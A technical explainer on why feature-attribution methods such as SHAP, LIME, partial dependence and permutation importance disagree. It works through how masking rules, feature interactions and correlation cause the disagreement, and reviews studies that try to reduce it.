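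The methods disagree about X₄ because it depends on X₃. Under marginal masking, learning that X₄ = 1 adds 2 to the expected output. Under conditional masking, it also raises the probability that X₃ = 1 from 50 to 88 per cent. The ratio r is therefore 1.76 for X₃ = 1 and 0.24 for X₃ = −1. Putting these into the formula gives δ = 0.5 × 0.76 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.76) × (−1) = 0.76, which accounts for the gap between 2 and 2.76.

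X₃ and X₄ enter the model as separate terms, yet the last line of the table shows that their pure and full effects differ widely under conditional masking. Once X₃ is known to be 1, the expected value of X₄ is already 1, so learning X₄ adds nothing. Conditional masking thus creates an interaction in v that the model doesn't contain. Herbinger and colleagues list the same formula for the pure and full conditional effects of X₄, but their own definition of a full effect gives 2(x₄ − x₃), which is 0 for this row.

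### When the scores must be equal

The guarantee for additive models takes only a few lines to derive. Write the model as a constant plus one function gᵢ for each feature. Under marginal masking, an unknown feature contributes its average, E[gᵢ(Xᵢ)], and a known one contributes gᵢ(xᵢ). Learning feature i therefore always changes the prediction by

gᵢ(xᵢ) − E[gᵢ(Xᵢ)]

whichever other features are already known. The pure effect is this number, and so is the full effect. The Shapley value is an average of copies of it, so it's the same number again. Nothing in the argument requires the features to be independent. Laberge and colleagues prove a corresponding result for partial dependence, SHAP and a version of permutation importance that measures changes in predictions instead of loss. If the three use the same background sample and the model is additive, they agree whatever the sample contains.

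Conditional masking replaces E[gⱼ(Xⱼ)] with the average of gⱼ given the known features. The two averages are equal if the features are independent, which is a stronger requirement than zero correlation. So for an additive model with independent features, all six combinations of masking (marginal or conditional) and counting (pure, partial or full) give the same scores.

For baseline masking to match the marginal result, gᵢ at the baseline must also equal its average, because masking gives gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(bᵢ), where b is the baseline row. If the baseline is the mean, this condition holds when gᵢ is linear but not always when it is curved. Take f = a² + 0.5b with independent features that have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, at a = b = 1. Masking with the mean gives a score of 1 to a and 0.5 to b. Marginal SHAP gives a score of 0 to a, because the average of a² is already 1, and 0.5 to b. The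 two methods rank the features in opposite orders, even though the model is additive and the features are independent.

The conditions depend on which choices differ between the two methods:

| What differs between the methods | What guarantees equal scores |
|---|---|
| Counting of interactions, under marginal masking | An additive model |
| Counting of interactions, under conditional masking | An additive model and independent features |
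| Marginal or conditional masking | Independent features |
| Both of the above | An additive model and independent features |
| Marginal masking or a baseline at the mean | A linear model, or independent features and a model that is linear in each feature separately |

The last row is from Fumagalli and colleagues. A model that is linear in each feature separately may contain products of different features, such as x₁x₂, but not squares.

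These conditions are sufficient for scores to be exactly equal, which is more than most users need, since two methods can agree on the top three features while their scores differ. Whether the conditions hold also depends on which output is being explained. Logistic regression is additive on the log-odds scale, but converting log-odds to a probability introduces interactions. Suppose two features each raise the log-odds by 2 from a baseline of 0. The first feature revealed raises the probability from 50 to 88 per cent, and the second raises it only from 88 to 98. Each feature then has a pure effect of 38 percentage points, a SHAP value of 24 and a full effect of 10, whereas on the log-odds scale all three would be 2.

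### Splitting the data to reduce disagreement

Few useful models are fully additive, but a model may be close to additive within a region of the data. Regional methods search for such regions and explain each one separately, using only its rows as the background.

Early versions dealt mainly with interactions. VINE (2019) clustered the curves that show how each row's prediction changes with one feature, and REPID (2022) grew a decision tree to find regions where those curves have similar shapes. A tree describes each region with a short rule, but REPID needed a separate tree for every feature of interest. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) introduced GADGET, which finds one set of regions for several features at once and also works with SHAP. FD-Trees, by Laberge and colleagues, uses a single tree to bring partial dependence,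 SHAP and permutation importance into closer agreement. Transformation trees (2023) targeted dependence between features rather than interactions.

GRANITE can target either source. It starts with all the rows and tries splitting them on each feature at up to 40 thresholds. For each split, it recomputes the two attributions within each part and measures the difference between them. It keeps the split that leaves the least disagreement, repeats the process within each part, and then removes splits that reduced disagreement too little to justify the extra region.

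In the toy model, splitting on X₂ turns the interaction into a linear term, because 3X₁X₂ equals 3X₁ wherever X₂ = 1. All three marginal methods then return (3, 0, 1, 2) for the row of ones. A second split, on X₃, also removes the dependence, and all six methods return (3, 0, 0, 0).

The drawback of this agreement is that X₂ and X₃ now score zero, although both affect the output. They are constant within the region, so their influence appears only in the rule that defines it. The scores also now explain why this row's output differs from the average of 3 among similar rows, rather than from the overall average of 0. Users therefore need both the scores and the rule for a full explanation.

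Herbinger and colleagues tested GRANITE on about 17,000 hours of bicycle rental data with gradient-boosted trees, a neural network and a random forest. They learned the regions on training data and measured the remaining disagreement on test data, averaging over five random seeds. The table gives the range across the three models as a percentage of the disagreement without splits. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight regions.

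| Methods compared | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence and single-row curves | 26–30% | 10–12% | 3–4% |
| Permutation importance and its pure counterpart | 36–42% | 12–16% | 3–6% |
| Partial dependence and its conditional counterpart | 36–37% | 15–18% | 11–16% |
| Permutation importance and conditional feature importance | 21–26% | 6–10% | 2–5% |

The first two comparisons isolate interactions and the last two isolate dependence between features. Most of the disagreement disappeared within two levels of splits for all three types of model, which supports the theory's explanation of its cause.

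Splitting the data made the two methods agree about the working-day feature. Across the whole dataset, permutation importance ranked the feature second. Conditional feature importance gave it no importance, because the day of the week and the holiday feature together determine its value. The model relies on the feature, but another model could predict as well without it. After GRANITE split the data by hour and working day, both methods gave the feature no importance within the regions, though it still helped to define them.

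The percentages probably overstate the improvement because predictions vary less within a region than across the whole dataset. This shrinks all the scores, and so also the distance between two sets of scores. Laberge and colleagues identified this effect in their own experiments, where even random splits consistently reduced the measured disagreement. Herbinger and colleagues report no comparison with random splits.

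Laberge and colleagues compared FD-Trees with random trees and with ordinary decision trees fitted to the model's output, using 60 random forests and boosted trees across six datasets. The ordinary trees, which are designed to make predictions within each region as similar as possible, produced the smallest scores, but FD-Trees produced significantly less disagreement than either alternative. Smaller scores can't explain that result, so removing interactions must have contributed.

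Both experiments measured distances between scores instead of comparing rankings. Laberge and colleagues chose distances because guarantees about ranks are extremely difficult to prove. The methods can still rank two features with close scores in a different order after a 90 per cent fall in distance.

### Smooth effects and groups of features

GRANITE works best when the model's behaviour changes abruptly, as it does between working days and weekends. Smooth interactions are harder. Suppose the output is x₁x₂, the features are independent with a mean of 0, and x₂ is spread evenly between −1 and 1. Splitting the range of x₂ into k equal regions reduces the average squared gap between pure and full effects to 1/k² of its original value. Eight regions leave under 2 per cent of the squared gap, but the typical gap is still an eighth of its original size. Halving that gap takes sixteen regions,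 and a model with several smooth interactions may need splits on several features at once.

GRANITE's explanations can quickly become unwieldy. For a neural network trained on a simulated robot arm with eight features, it divided the data into eight regions, leaving 64 separate curves to read. Herbinger and colleagues then left interactions between pairs of features in the explanation and split the data only to reduce interactions among three or more. This lowered the number of regions to four, although in two of them the methods still disagreed strongly about one pair. Memory use also grows with the square of the number of rows, so the regions usually come from a sample of one or two thousand rows.

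An alternative is to group features instead of splitting rows. Laberge and Ahmad (2026) prove in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping* that when methods score groups of features, their disagreement comes from interactions between groups. Interactions within a group cause no disagreement because their full effect is attributed to that group.

This approach suits the toy model because the interaction is between X₁ and X₂ and the dependence is between X₃ and X₄. If each pair forms a group, all six combinations of masking and counting give both groups a score of 3 for the row of ones. This agreement requires no splits, and the scores still compare the row with the overall average. However, they no longer show how much X₃ and X₄ each contributed, which is where the methods disagreed. Whether that matters depends on the features. A doctor may be content with one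 score for six related blood measurements, but a loan applicant needs to know which item on the form to change.

### What the guarantees leave out

The theorems apply to exact averages, but software estimates those averages from a limited number of rows and feature subsets, so two methods that must agree in theory can differ in practice. Conditional masking adds a second source of error because the software must also estimate how the masked features depend on the known ones. Fumagalli and colleagues state that they do not address the choice of estimator.

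The guarantees don't cover plain gradients, because a gradient measures a feature's slope rather than its contribution. On a smooth additive model, integrated gradients accumulates the slope of gᵢ from the baseline to the row, which gives gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(bᵢ), so it must agree with occlusion and SHAP from the same baseline. It also matches baseline SHAP on products of different features such as x₁x₂, which both methods split equally when the baseline is zero. On x₁²x₂, however, integrated gradients gives x₁ two thirds of the output, while SHAP gives it half.

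Fumagalli and colleagues note that their framework doesn't fully cover methods based on distance. The most important of these is LIME, because most recent studies compare SHAP with it. LIME's kernel width, for instance, is neither a choice of masking nor a choice of how to count interactions. Amoukou and Brunel cite an earlier theoretical result that changing one of LIME's settings can make an important feature's coefficient become zero.

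An additive model with independent features therefore doesn't guarantee that SHAP and LIME agree. A linear fit to 3a + b recovers the slopes, so LIME ranks a first for the row above, while SHAP ranks b first. When the two methods agree on real data, the reason must be something other than these theorems.

### What to check before calling two methods contradictory

Because so many differences are legitimate, Sarpong and Commey propose an order of checks in their July 2026 survey:

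1. Confirm that both methods explain the same output and define the features in the same way. A score for a probability isn't comparable with one for log-odds, nor is a score for a whole category comparable with scores for its separate columns.
2. Compare the masking rules and the baselines.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by running it again with a much larger computing budget.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three checks find no difference that could explain it.

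The conflict between SHAP and LIME over home ownership in the credit-risk audit would fail the second check, because LIME has no masking rule that corresponds to SHAP's. The low correlation between Deep SHAP and Kernel SHAP on the fraud detector is more likely to be a real problem. Both estimate Shapley values, so if they used the same output and background sample, the likely cause is approximation error, and the third check would show which estimate was inaccurate.

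GRANITE's first theorem suggests adding a check to the list for whether both methods count interactions in the same way. Even when occlusion and SHAP explain the same output from the same baseline with no approximation error, they will give different scores if the model has interactions. An analyst following Sarpong and Commey's procedure would report this as a substantive disagreement, although it is only the difference between a full and a partial effect.

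The checks are possible only if a study reports its choices, so Sarpong and Commey also propose a ten-item reporting checklist. It covers the output, features, baseline, masking rule, sampling design and random seeds, as well as the mathematical properties the method satisfies and any known weaknesses in the setting. It also includes a test of whether the attribution changes when the model's weights or the training labels are randomised, and at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability.

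## Does low feature correlation produce agreement?

Researchers often blame correlated features when attribution methods disagree. If income and account balance carry nearly the same information, one method may credit income and another the balance. In *I Choose You*, Dietz, Schleicher and colleagues (2025) tested whether choosing features more carefully before training would make the methods agree more. They ran the test on systems that detect network attacks.

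Theory partly supports the idea that low feature correlation produces agreement. If two methods differ only in whether they use marginal or conditional masking, they give equal scores when the features are independent. A model with two features is enough to show how much their scores can differ when the features are correlated.

### Two features and one correlation

The linear model f = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ has two jointly normal features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is r. The expected prediction is 0 when neither feature is known and f when both are known. When only one is known, the masking rule determines the prediction.

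Marginal masking fills in the unknown feature independently of the known one, so the unknown feature contributes its average, which is 0. SHAP therefore gives x₁ the score b₁x₁ and x₂ the score b₂x₂, and neither score depends on r.

Under conditional masking, knowing x₁ changes the expected value of x₂ from 0 to r·x₁, and knowing x₂ does the same for x₁. This gives

v({1}) = b₁x₁ + b₂·r·x₁

v({2}) = b₂x₂ + b₁·r·x₂

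The SHAP value of x₁ averages what it adds when revealed first and what it adds when revealed second:

φ₁ = ½ v({1}) + ½ [f − v({2})] = b₁x₁ + (r/2)(b₂x₁ − b₁x₂)

The score of x₂ changes by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the total stays the same. Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, derive the same formulas for a model with one gene and one measure of disease.

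Now suppose the model ignores x₂, so that b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0. With r = 0.9 and both features equal to 1, marginal SHAP returns (1, 0) and conditional SHAP returns (0.55, 0.45). Conditional SHAP gives x₂ almost half the credit, although changing x₂ never changes the output. It gets that credit because x₂ alone predicts the output fairly well.

The table repeats the calculation for other correlations. The last column is the share of all rows in which conditional SHAP gives the ignored feature the larger absolute score. This share equals arcsin(r)/π.

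| Correlation | Marginal SHAP at (1, 1) | Conditional SHAP at (1, 1) | Rows where the ignored feature ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0% |
| 0.2 | (1, 0) | (0.90, 0.10) | 6% |
| 0.5 | (1, 0) | (0.75, 0.25) | 17% |
| 0.9 | (1, 0) | (0.55, 0.45) | 36% |

The disagreement between these two methods shrinks steadily as the feature correlation r falls, but there is no threshold below which it disappears.

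### What each masking rule gets wrong

Marginal masking can create rows that make no sense, such as a 22-year-old applicant with thirty years in the same job. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that this happens often with correlated features, and that a variant that draws each masked value separately makes it worse. Ordinary marginal masking draws the masked values together, so they at least fit each other.

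Marginal masking can create impossible rows when features are correlated. These rows do no harm with a linear model, which has the same slope everywhere, but a boosted-tree model was not trained on such rows, so its predictions for them are unconstrained. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) warns that marginal masking can therefore inflate the apparent importance of correlated features. Recent releases of TreeSHAP still use marginal masking by default.

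Conditional masking avoids impossible rows but credits features that the model doesn't use. A score of 0.45 for an ignored feature would mislead an auditor checking whether a lender's model uses age, but it is a reasonable answer for a researcher asking which features carry information about the prediction. Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting marginal TreeSHAP by default and discussing the conditional version when the correlation is structural, such as when one column is a function of another.

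The formulas also help reconcile conflicting accounts of what SHAP does with correlated features. Salih (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Multicollinearity*, writes that only one of two collinear features gets a high score. According to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025), SHAP sometimes gives one feature a positive score and the other a negative one, and sometimes spreads the importance across both.

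Marginal SHAP values follow the model's weights, so they can differ widely between models that make similar predictions. When x₁ and x₂ are strongly correlated, models with weights of (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (2, −1) make similar predictions, but at the row (1, 1) their marginal SHAP values equal their weights. Conditional SHAP with r = 0.9 gives (0.55, 0.45), (0.50, 0.50) and (0.65, 0.35), which are much closer together. Correlation can therefore make feature rankings flip when a model is retrained. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports this instability in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets.

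### Why low correlation is not enough

Low feature correlation removes only one source of disagreement between attribution methods. The features in the model 3a + b were independent, yet the gradient and SHAP ranked them in opposite orders because the two methods measure different things. Interactions between features can also make methods disagree, even when correlations are weak.

Low correlation doesn't rule out disagreement caused by dependence between features, because correlation measures only linear relationships. Let x₁ follow a standard normal distribution and let x₂ = x₁². Their correlation is zero, although x₁ determines x₂. Suppose the model's output is x₂, which averages 1. In the row where x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 4, marginal SHAP attributes 0 to x₁ and 3 to x₂, while conditional SHAP attributes 1.5 to each because either feature alone is enough to work out the output.

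Ordinary tables also contain pairs of features that are uncorrelated but dependent. For example, one column might number the days of the week from 0 for Sunday to 6 for Saturday, while another is 1 from Monday to Friday and 0 at the weekend. Their correlation is zero because the weekend falls at both ends of the scale, yet the day number determines the other column. A correlation matrix would not reveal this dependence. Predicting each feature from all the others with a flexible model is a better check, and it can also detect features that depend on several others at once.

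### Agreement under strong correlation

Low correlation isn't necessary for agreement either. In the two-feature model, marginal SHAP, occlusion and integrated gradients all give x₁ a score of b₁x₁ when the baseline is the mean, even if r is 0.99. Marginal and conditional SHAP also agree on any row where b₂x₁ = b₁x₂, such as when the two features have equal weights and equal values.

SHAP and LIME can agree on correlated features for a similar reason. As Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues explain in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2023), the original versions of both methods treat features as independent. Correlation may make their explanations unrealistic, but it can affect both in the same way.

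Sengupta, Khadka and colleagues (2026) tested this on a small scale in *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio*. They propose a global measure called ExCIR, which scores features from the data and the model's outputs without perturbing any rows. They compared it with SHAP and LIME on simulated data from vehicles with 20 sensors, increasing the correlation within groups of related sensors, such as the tyre channels. SHAP and LIME stayed closely aligned as the correlation rose, while ExCIR's ranking gradually diverged from theirs.

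The top-eight lists for the same simulated vehicles show a similar pattern. SHAP and LIME shared seven features, and both ranked speed first and lateral acceleration second. ExCIR shared four features with SHAP and three with LIME. Two random rankings of 20 features would share about three of their top eight.

Sengupta and colleagues explain that ExCIR tends to pick one representative from each correlated group, whereas SHAP and LIME spread the credit across the group. But the published formula for ExCIR uses only the mean and spread of the feature and of the output, each computed separately. Shuffling the outputs among the rows would leave every score unchanged, so the formula can't measure whether a feature varies with the prediction. ExCIR's divergence therefore provides little evidence about correlation. The result for SHAP and LIME doesn't depend on this formula, but it comes from a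 single simulated dataset.

### The Bank of England simulation

A larger simulation appears to support the idea that low correlation produces agreement. In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino generated two datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other, where the median absolute correlation was about 0.20. In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise.

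The study trained a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosting model and a neural network on each dataset. It then compared the feature rankings from SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and permutation importance with the ranking of the true weights, and repeated the whole procedure 500 times.

With independent features, all the methods came close to a rank correlation of 1 with the true ranking. With correlated features, the median rank correlation typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative values. In many runs, features among the three most important fell far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

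The simulation measures how well each method matches the truth, but its results for independent features also imply that the methods largely agreed with each other. Two rankings that each have a correlation of 0.98 with a third must have a correlation of at least 0.92 with each other. This agreement fits the guarantee for additive models with independent features.

The correlated case is harder to interpret. Two rankings that each have a correlation of 0.5 with the truth could have any correlation with each other from −0.5 to 1, so the methods may have made the same errors. Some errors may also come from the model rather than the explanations. If a random forest learned to rely on a substitute for an important feature, a faithful attribution would credit the substitute and still count as a mistake here.

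Cickovic and Serafino stress that even mild correlation did this much damage. In the two-feature example, a correlation of 0.2 moved only a tenth of the credit. But when the median is 0.20 across 50 features, some pairs can be much more strongly correlated, and when many features have similar weights, small shifts can reorder the ranking. A low average correlation is therefore weak evidence that attribution methods will agree.

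### Selecting features before training

Dietz and colleagues measured agreement between methods directly. They used sign agreement for the top five features under SHAP and LIME, plus a stricter measure that counted how many features matched in order before the first mismatch.

The study tried six ways of choosing ten features before training. One groups correlated features into clusters and keeps one feature from each cluster. Another, SelectKBest, scores each feature separately against the outcome, so it can choose several features that carry the same information. The other four use a random forest to assess which features are useful.

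Their first experiments used synthetic data, starting with five informative features and adding between 10 and 50 more of a single type. They generated 250 datasets of 1,000 rows for each combination and explained a random forest. The results depended on what they had added:

| Added features | Agreement between SHAP and LIME | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | Highest overlap with clustering; SelectKBest did worse than no selection | Fell with SelectKBest |
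| Linear combinations of other features | Slight advantage for clustering | Stable with every selection method |
| Pure noise | Clustering did worse than no selection | Fell with clustering |
| More informative features | Overlap stayed steady with selection and fell without it | Held up only when the model kept all features |

Clustering worked best on exact copies because the data then contained only five distinct features, and it found all five. It failed on noise because unrelated noise columns form their own clusters, and the method may keep some of them.

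Choosing features at random, shown in the last row of the table, produced the best agreement on order but drastically lower accuracy. Dietz and colleagues suspect that random selection often left one strong feature among several weak ones, which made it easy for SHAP and LIME to agree on which feature ranked first. If so, the methods agreed more because the model had worse features, which should worry anyone who treats agreement as a goal.

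The researchers then turned to three real datasets of network traffic:

| Dataset | Features before processing | Records |
|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017 | 77 | almost 700,000 |
| CIDDS-001 | 14 | over 8 million |
| Edge-IIoTset | 35 | over 2 million |

They trained a random forest and a neural network on each dataset, with and without selection. For each class of traffic (benign or malicious), they averaged agreement over 100 test records from each of three data splits.

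Feature selection improved agreement modestly and inconsistently. On CICIDS2017, it cut about 70 features to ten, but for the neural network most selection methods raised agreement only marginally. The method with the largest gain also lowered the model's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, by roughly 5 per cent. On Edge-IIoTset, SHAP and LIME already had almost the same top five features for the random forest without selection. For the neural network, selection sometimes made agreement on feature order significantly worse. The best selection method varied between models and datasets without a clear pattern.

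The small gains look even weaker compared with chance. Two random top-five lists share 7 per cent of their entries on average when drawn from 70 features, and 50 per cent when drawn from ten. If the signs must also match, and each is equally likely to be positive or negative, these figures fall to about 4 and 25 per cent. Cutting 70 features to ten should therefore raise the overlap even if it does not reduce correlation.

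The study undermines the advice to drop correlated features to make explanations agree. It can't show that correlation is harmless, because feature selection changes the number of features and the model as well as the correlations.

### What the remedies cost

Dropping a feature can lose information even when another feature is highly correlated with it. Dietz and colleagues showed this with two such inputs, one linear and one exponential, and an outcome equal to their sum. A linear regression had a mean squared error of 0.00 with both inputs, but 0.53 or 69.8 with only one, depending on which it kept. A random forest's error rose only from 0.56 to about 0.6.

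The loss can sometimes be avoided. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* took the top 25 features by SHAP value and removed the lower-ranked member of highly correlated pairs until 20 were left. The results suggested that this could improve on using the original top 20. But the procedure never removed a top-ten feature, even when it was correlated with another. It also used SHAP's ranking to decide what to drop, though correlation may already have distorted that ranking, which is the problem the procedure was meant to address.

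Another option is to remove features temporarily. Modified Index Position, a method that Salih and colleagues describe, removes the top feature, retrains the model, explains it again and repeats the process. A feature that rises quickly once higher-ranked features are removed moves up the final list. On data from 500 airline passengers, this moved ease of online booking from fifteenth place under SHAP to fifth. The method requires repeated retraining, and the final list describes a series of models instead of the one in use.

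Whitening transforms correlated features into uncorrelated ones. The new features are mixtures of the old, so a loan applicant would learn that some combination of income, age and savings counted against them. Whitening can also change which features look useful. Sufficiency is meant to capture how well the top-ranked features predict on their own. *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025), an earlier paper on ExCIR, reports that whitening lowered ExCIR's sufficiency score from 0.88 to 0.32.

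Grouping keeps the model and its features unchanged. As in the earlier toy model, giving each correlated pair a single score removes the disagreement but hides how much each feature contributed. Cickovic and Serafino favour reporting scores for groups such as credit behaviour or socioeconomic status, but warn that defining meaningful groups can become a research project in itself when many variables are correlated.

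Conditional SHAP accounts for feature dependence directly, but it relies on estimated conditional distributions. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the calculation needs these distributions across subsets of features, and that the true distributions are usually unknown. Salih's review describes an early version of conditional SHAP that offered four ways to estimate them, so the estimation method is another choice on which two analysts can differ.

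Conditional SHAP estimates vary between runs, although not necessarily more than marginal ones. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) tested both on diabetes data with eight features. The top three features matched in 83.9 per cent of pairs of runs with conditional SHAP and 77.0 per cent with marginal SHAP.

Switching from marginal to conditional SHAP makes the masked rows more plausible, but it may reduce agreement with LIME. When a linear model ignores a feature, LIME fits a slope of about zero to it and marginal SHAP gives it a score of zero, while conditional SHAP gives it 0.45 in the earlier example. The switch may also make explanations harder to follow. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, analysts rated the SHAP variant that treats all masked features as independent as the clearest.

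Conditional masking also doesn't settle how to divide credit among correlated features. Asymmetric Shapley values count only the feature orders in which causes come before their effects. In the two-feature example with r = 0.9, they return (1, 0) if x₁ causes x₂ and (0.1, 0.9) if x₂ causes x₁. The model and the data are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assumed causal direction.

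The assumed causal direction also affects attributions on real data. Van de Wiel and colleagues studied 845 people with colorectal cancer and divided a model's predictive performance among genes, disease state and other features. For one linear model, ordinary conditional Shapley values gave 0.075 to genes and 0.118 to disease state. Assuming that genes influence disease state changed these values to 0.143 and 0.058. That assumption is plausible for genes and tumours, but few lenders could say as confidently whether income drives account balance or the reverse.

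## Does a simpler model produce agreement?

A common piece of advice for getting attribution methods to agree is to use a simpler model, because Krishna and colleagues saw somewhat more disagreement on neural networks than on logistic regression. But a "simple" model could mean one with few parameters, shallow trees, linear effects or no interactions. Only the absence of interactions has a special role in the theory, and a model without interactions can still be very large.

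### A thousand trees against one

Boosted trees with one split each form an additive model, because each tree compares a single feature with a threshold and adds one of two numbers to the score. In a lender's model with a thousand such trees, 600 might split on income and 400 on missed payments. The 600 add up to a step function of income, and the 400 add up to a step function of missed payments. The model has thousands of fitted numbers, but because it is additive, partial dependence (measured from its average), SHAP and leave-one-out (which masks one feature while the others stay known) must give the same scores under marginal masking.

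A single tree with two levels of splits and four leaves can compute exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of two binary features is 1, and 0 otherwise. If the features are independent coin flips, the average output is 0.5. For the row (1, 0), learning either feature alone leaves the expected output at 0.5, and learning the other raises it to 1. Partial dependence measures the first change and gives each feature 0, leave-one-out measures the second and gives each 0.5, and SHAP averages the two and gives each 0.25.

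| Model, in a row where the output is 1 | Partial dependence | SHAP | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or of two features | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Odd number of ones among four features | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

All features in a model get the same score, so each number applies to every one of them. The second line extends exclusive-or to four features. The gap between SHAP and leave-one-out widens because SHAP splits the same 0.5 among four features instead of two. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) uses a similar function, the product of several independent features centred at zero, to argue that Shapley values mean little for non-additive models even when the features are uncorrelated.

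A study that compared only rankings would miss the disagreement over exclusive-or, since the two features tie under every method. The rankings differ if the model also includes a third coin flip that adds 0.4 to the output when it equals 1. In a row where it equals 1, this third feature scores 0.2 under all three methods, but partial dependence ranks it first, while SHAP and leave-one-out rank it last.

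Attribution methods can agree on some features even when the model is additive only in those features. *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model* (2022) describes a model with 202 trees of depth two and a constraint that kept two features, a date and an indicator for being female, from interacting with any others. For those two, the plot of SHAP values was exactly parallel to the partial dependence curve. For the other features, the SHAP values scattered vertically around a trend. A lender who mainly needs consistent attributions for age could therefore constrain age alone.

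Agreement can also depend on whether the methods explain a model's log-odds or its probabilities. Like logistic regression, one-split boosted trees for classification are normally additive in log-odds but not in probabilities. According to *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021), the Shapley values of the same logistic model can differ in sign and in the top feature between the two scales. When the features vary little, the sign and top feature change at the same boundaries on both scales, presumably because the conversion from log-odds to probability is nearly linear over a narrow range.

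An analyst can check how additive a model is by adding up its partial dependence curves and measuring the share of the variance in its predictions that the sum reproduces on new data, as Selbæk and Hammer (2026) do in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. The share is 1 for the thousand one-split trees and 0 for exclusive-or. They prove that no additive summary can reproduce a larger share if the features are independent. If the features are dependent, another additive summary can, and on their 13 real datasets 48 per cent of the results for other explanation methods beat the sum of the curves. A low share on correlated data may therefore understate how additive a model is in practice.

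### The boy on the Titanic

The best-known example of interactions causing problems for feature attribution has only three features. In *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2020, first released in 2019), Gosiewska and Biecek trained a random forest to predict survival on the Titanic from age, sex and ticket class. The model gave a two-year-old boy in second class a 96 per cent chance of surviving, and they explained this prediction with LIME, SHAP and Break Down. Break Down introduces the features in one chosen order instead of averaging over all possible orders.

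| Feature | LIME | SHAP | Break Down: sex, class, age | Break Down: sex, age, class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.41 | −0.09 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Class | −0.03 | 0.24 | −0.07 | 0.48 |
| Age | −0.16 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.27 |

The two Break Down results are clear evidence of an interaction, because only the order differs between them. Travelling in second class lowers the boy's chances by 7 percentage points when his age is unknown and raises them by 48 points when it is known. This 55-point difference is about as large as the gap between this prediction and the average one.

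The conflict between LIME and SHAP is weaker evidence, because a model with no interactions could have produced the same pattern. Gosiewska and Biecek suggest that interactions may be the cause, but the signs are reversed for all three features, which suggests a simpler one. The data codes men as 0 and women as 1. If LIME's scores are slopes, they mean that the predicted chance of survival is higher for women, falls with age and falls slightly from first class to third. The boy is coded as 0, is younger than average and is in a better class than most passengers, so multiplying each slope by his difference from the average gives a contribution with the opposite sign. The signs would also flip if LIME had explained the probability of death.

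Gosiewska and Biecek also varied the model's complexity while keeping the data fixed. On each of 28 datasets they trained a random forest and boosted trees with a maximum depth of one, two or three. They explained 50 predictions per model with a version of Break Down that reports interactions when it finds them. The table gives the share of explanations with at least one interaction, calculated from the paper's results for each dataset.

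| Model | All 28 datasets | German Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, depth 1 | 15% | 0% |
| Boosted trees, depth 2 | 33% | 34% |
| Boosted trees, depth 3 | 46% | 26% |
| Random forest | 51% | 28% |

These counts give 36 per cent across the four models, about half the 71 per cent reported in the paper's text. Deeper trees produced more interactions on average, but on German Credit, trees of depth three produced fewer than trees of depth two.

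The 15 per cent for depth one is odd, since those models are additive. Gosiewska and Biecek blame correlations in the data. However, their procedure replaces a feature's value without regard to the others, and correlation can't create an interaction in an additive model when features are masked that way. A more likely cause is that they explained probabilities instead of log-odds. The experiment also counted interactions rather than measuring agreement between methods, so it supports the advice only when combined with the theory.

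### Models with known contributions

In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) tested LIME, SHAP, partial dependence and two less common methods on 2,000 formulas they generated. Each formula was a sum of terms involving one or more features, so they could compare the explanations with the true contribution of every term. Errors grew for all five methods with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction. SHAP had the smallest errors. LIME's errors seemed to shrink as features were added, but only because it failed to return an explanation for many of the harder formulas.

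SHAP's growing error probably comes from estimating the values, which is a different problem from disagreement over how to divide an interaction. Carmichael and Scheirer add up the scores of features that share a term before comparing them. Exact SHAP values should pass that test no matter how strong the interaction is, because the scores within a group add up to what the group contributes relative to its average.

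They also fitted two types of model to real data, including COMPAS and a FICO dataset on home equity credit. One type used smooth curves and the other a sum of small neural networks. The table gives the cosine distance between each explanation and the truth. This distance is 0 when the two sets of scores are proportional and 1 when they are unrelated.

| Data and model | Partial dependence | LIME | SHAP |
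|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, smooth curves | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.000 |
| COMPAS, neural networks | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| FICO, smooth curves | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.003 |
| FICO, neural networks | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.001 |

SHAP's scores nearly match the truth, so LIME is about as far from SHAP as it is from the truth. On the smooth-curve models, LIME's and SHAP's scores were very different. Curvature alone can cause such a difference. If a feature enters the model as x², its contribution at x = 2 is 4, but multiplying the slope at that point (4) by the feature's value (2) gives 8. LIME and SHAP can therefore differ widely even on an additive model, though a straight-line model would remove this particular gap.

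The errors for partial dependence are harder to interpret. On an additive model, partial dependence curves must match SHAP's up to a constant for each feature, so an uncorrected constant could account for much of the distance. Centring the curves, as Selbæk and Hammer do, avoids this problem.

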